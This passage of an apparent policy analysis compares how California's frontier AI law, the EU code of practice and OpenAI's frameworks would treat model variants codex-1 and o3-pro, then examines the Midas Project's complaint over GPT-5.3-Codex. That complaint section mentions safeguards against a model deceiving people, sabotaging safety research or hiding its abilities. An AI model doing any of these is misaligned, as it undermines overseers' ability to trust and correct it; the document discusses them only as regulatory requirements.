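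Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests to check whether a model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update. It may do so when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that the risks have changed. Running these tests on every update would remove the circularity in the Preparedness Framework's rule on incremental updates. But OpenAI only says it may run them, while developers who follow the EU code commit to running them at suitable points, which can depend on inference compute or on what the model can access. OpenAI may have set firmer rules in the full framework it gives the AI Office.

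The larger gap concerns California, whose Act requires OpenAI's framework to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". The Frontier Governance Framework contains no such explanation. OpenAI limits its commitment on updating reports to models "subject to the EU AI Act". It could argue that it uses the same triggers in California, since most of its models are available in both places, or that the lighter tests are its method. OpenAI states neither in the document, and a reader can't tell from it whether a new coding version or a pro version would get a transparency report.

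OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches", but it doesn't promise to publish the results of the lighter tests or its reasons for deciding that a Model Report needs no update.

### codex-1 and o3-pro under each rule

The table applies each set of rules to the two variants as if it had been in force in mid-2025. "No answer" means that the published text doesn't settle the point.

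| Rule | Variant | New, modified or unchanged | What OpenAI must test | What OpenAI must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Act | codex-1 | Modified; no answer on whether "substantially" | Whatever its own framework requires | A transparency report, if substantially modified |
| California Act | o3-pro | No answer; "unchanged" is the more natural reading | Whatever its own framework requires | A transparency report, if new or substantially modified |
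| EU code and guidelines | codex-1 | Same model, new version | Everything relevant to the change, before release, if the training materially undermined the case for o3 | A summary if needed to assess or reduce risk; none if similarly safe or safer |
| EU code and guidelines | o3-pro | Same model, probably a new version | The same, if the extra computing materially undermined the case for o3 | The same as for codex-1 |
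| Frontier Governance Framework | codex-1 | An updated model; no answer on "substantially modified" | A risk assessment if capabilities changed materially; otherwise lighter tests at OpenAI's discretion | Details at a model's launch; no answer for an update |
| Frontier Governance Framework | o3-pro | No answer | A risk assessment if the case for o3 no longer held; otherwise no answer | No answer |

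The California Act contains no tests of its own. It would have affected codex-1 mainly through its publication requirements, and the addendum already included much of what a transparency report must contain. OpenAI named the assessment it relied on and gave the Safety Advisory Group's finding. The Act requires only summaries, so OpenAI could probably still have left out the scores, but it would have had to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

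Even if OpenAI had owed a report for o3-pro, a sentence pointing to the o3 card might have been enough. The Act allows a developer to put the required information in a larger document, and OpenAI could have argued that its assessment of o3 also covered o3-pro. To argue this honestly, it would have needed to consider whether the o3 results still applied.

The EU code would have made more difference to testing. The code allows the kind of argument OpenAI made for codex-1, that further training hadn't substantially changed its capabilities, but the AI Office could have asked to see the evaluations behind it. For o3-pro, OpenAI would have had to argue that the gain from extra computing was immaterial. That would have been hardest to argue in biology, as under the Preparedness Framework.

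The code would also have dealt more directly with Codex's internet access. OpenAI had relied on the agent's lack of a connection as a protection, so it might well have listed this among the conditions for its justification of codex-1. If it had, letting users turn on internet access would have triggered an update, which OpenAI would have had to complete before 3 June 2025. The California Act would probably have required nothing new for the same change, since the model itself stayed the same.

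OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the least conclusive of the rules compared here, partly because it doesn't define when a version counts as a separate model. OpenAI promises to run automated tests on every model within the framework's scope before deployment. If codex-1 and o3-pro each counted as a separate model within that scope, both would have gone through those tests. If they were versions of o3, OpenAI could have decided that lighter tests, or none, were enough.

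### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT‑5.3‑Codex

The California Act leaves so much to a developer's own framework that its force depends on whether regulators can hold the developer to that framework. A dispute over GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity, raised this question within weeks of the Act taking effect.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the Act by not following its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

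OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had explained this interpretation in the system card for GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

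Critics rejected both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have either changed its plan before the release or admitted it hadn't followed it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them earlier. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the Act lets companies write their own plan and change it as needed.

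The text of the Act supports the critics' basic premise. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not for conduct. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief in another interpretation might excuse its statements about compliance but not the failure to comply.

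Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and his office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The complaint therefore shows that a framework can be legally binding, but not that anyone will enforce it when the wording is disputed.

A complaint about an untested variant would be harder to win than the Midas Project's, which could point to specific safeguards and a rating that OpenAI had announced. The coverage rule in the Preparedness Framework depends on words such as "plausible" and "significant". OpenAI could defend almost any reasonable reading of them, and the evidence needed to challenge it would be inside the company. An employee who works on these risks could report a suspected breach to the Attorney General, and the Act forbids the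 company to retaliate.

It is also less certain now that breaking the Preparedness Framework would break the Act, because since May 2026 OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for California. OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, so a court might still consult the older one, but OpenAI could argue that only the newer one is binding. The newer one makes fewer specific commitments, and where it says only that OpenAI "may" run tests, a violation would be difficult to prove.

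The Act's ban on misleading statements doesn't depend on which framework applies. It covers what a developer says about the catastrophic risks of its frontier models and how it manages those risks. If OpenAI released another pro model today and said "full safety details" were in an older card, it would need a reasonable basis for believing that the older results still described the new product.
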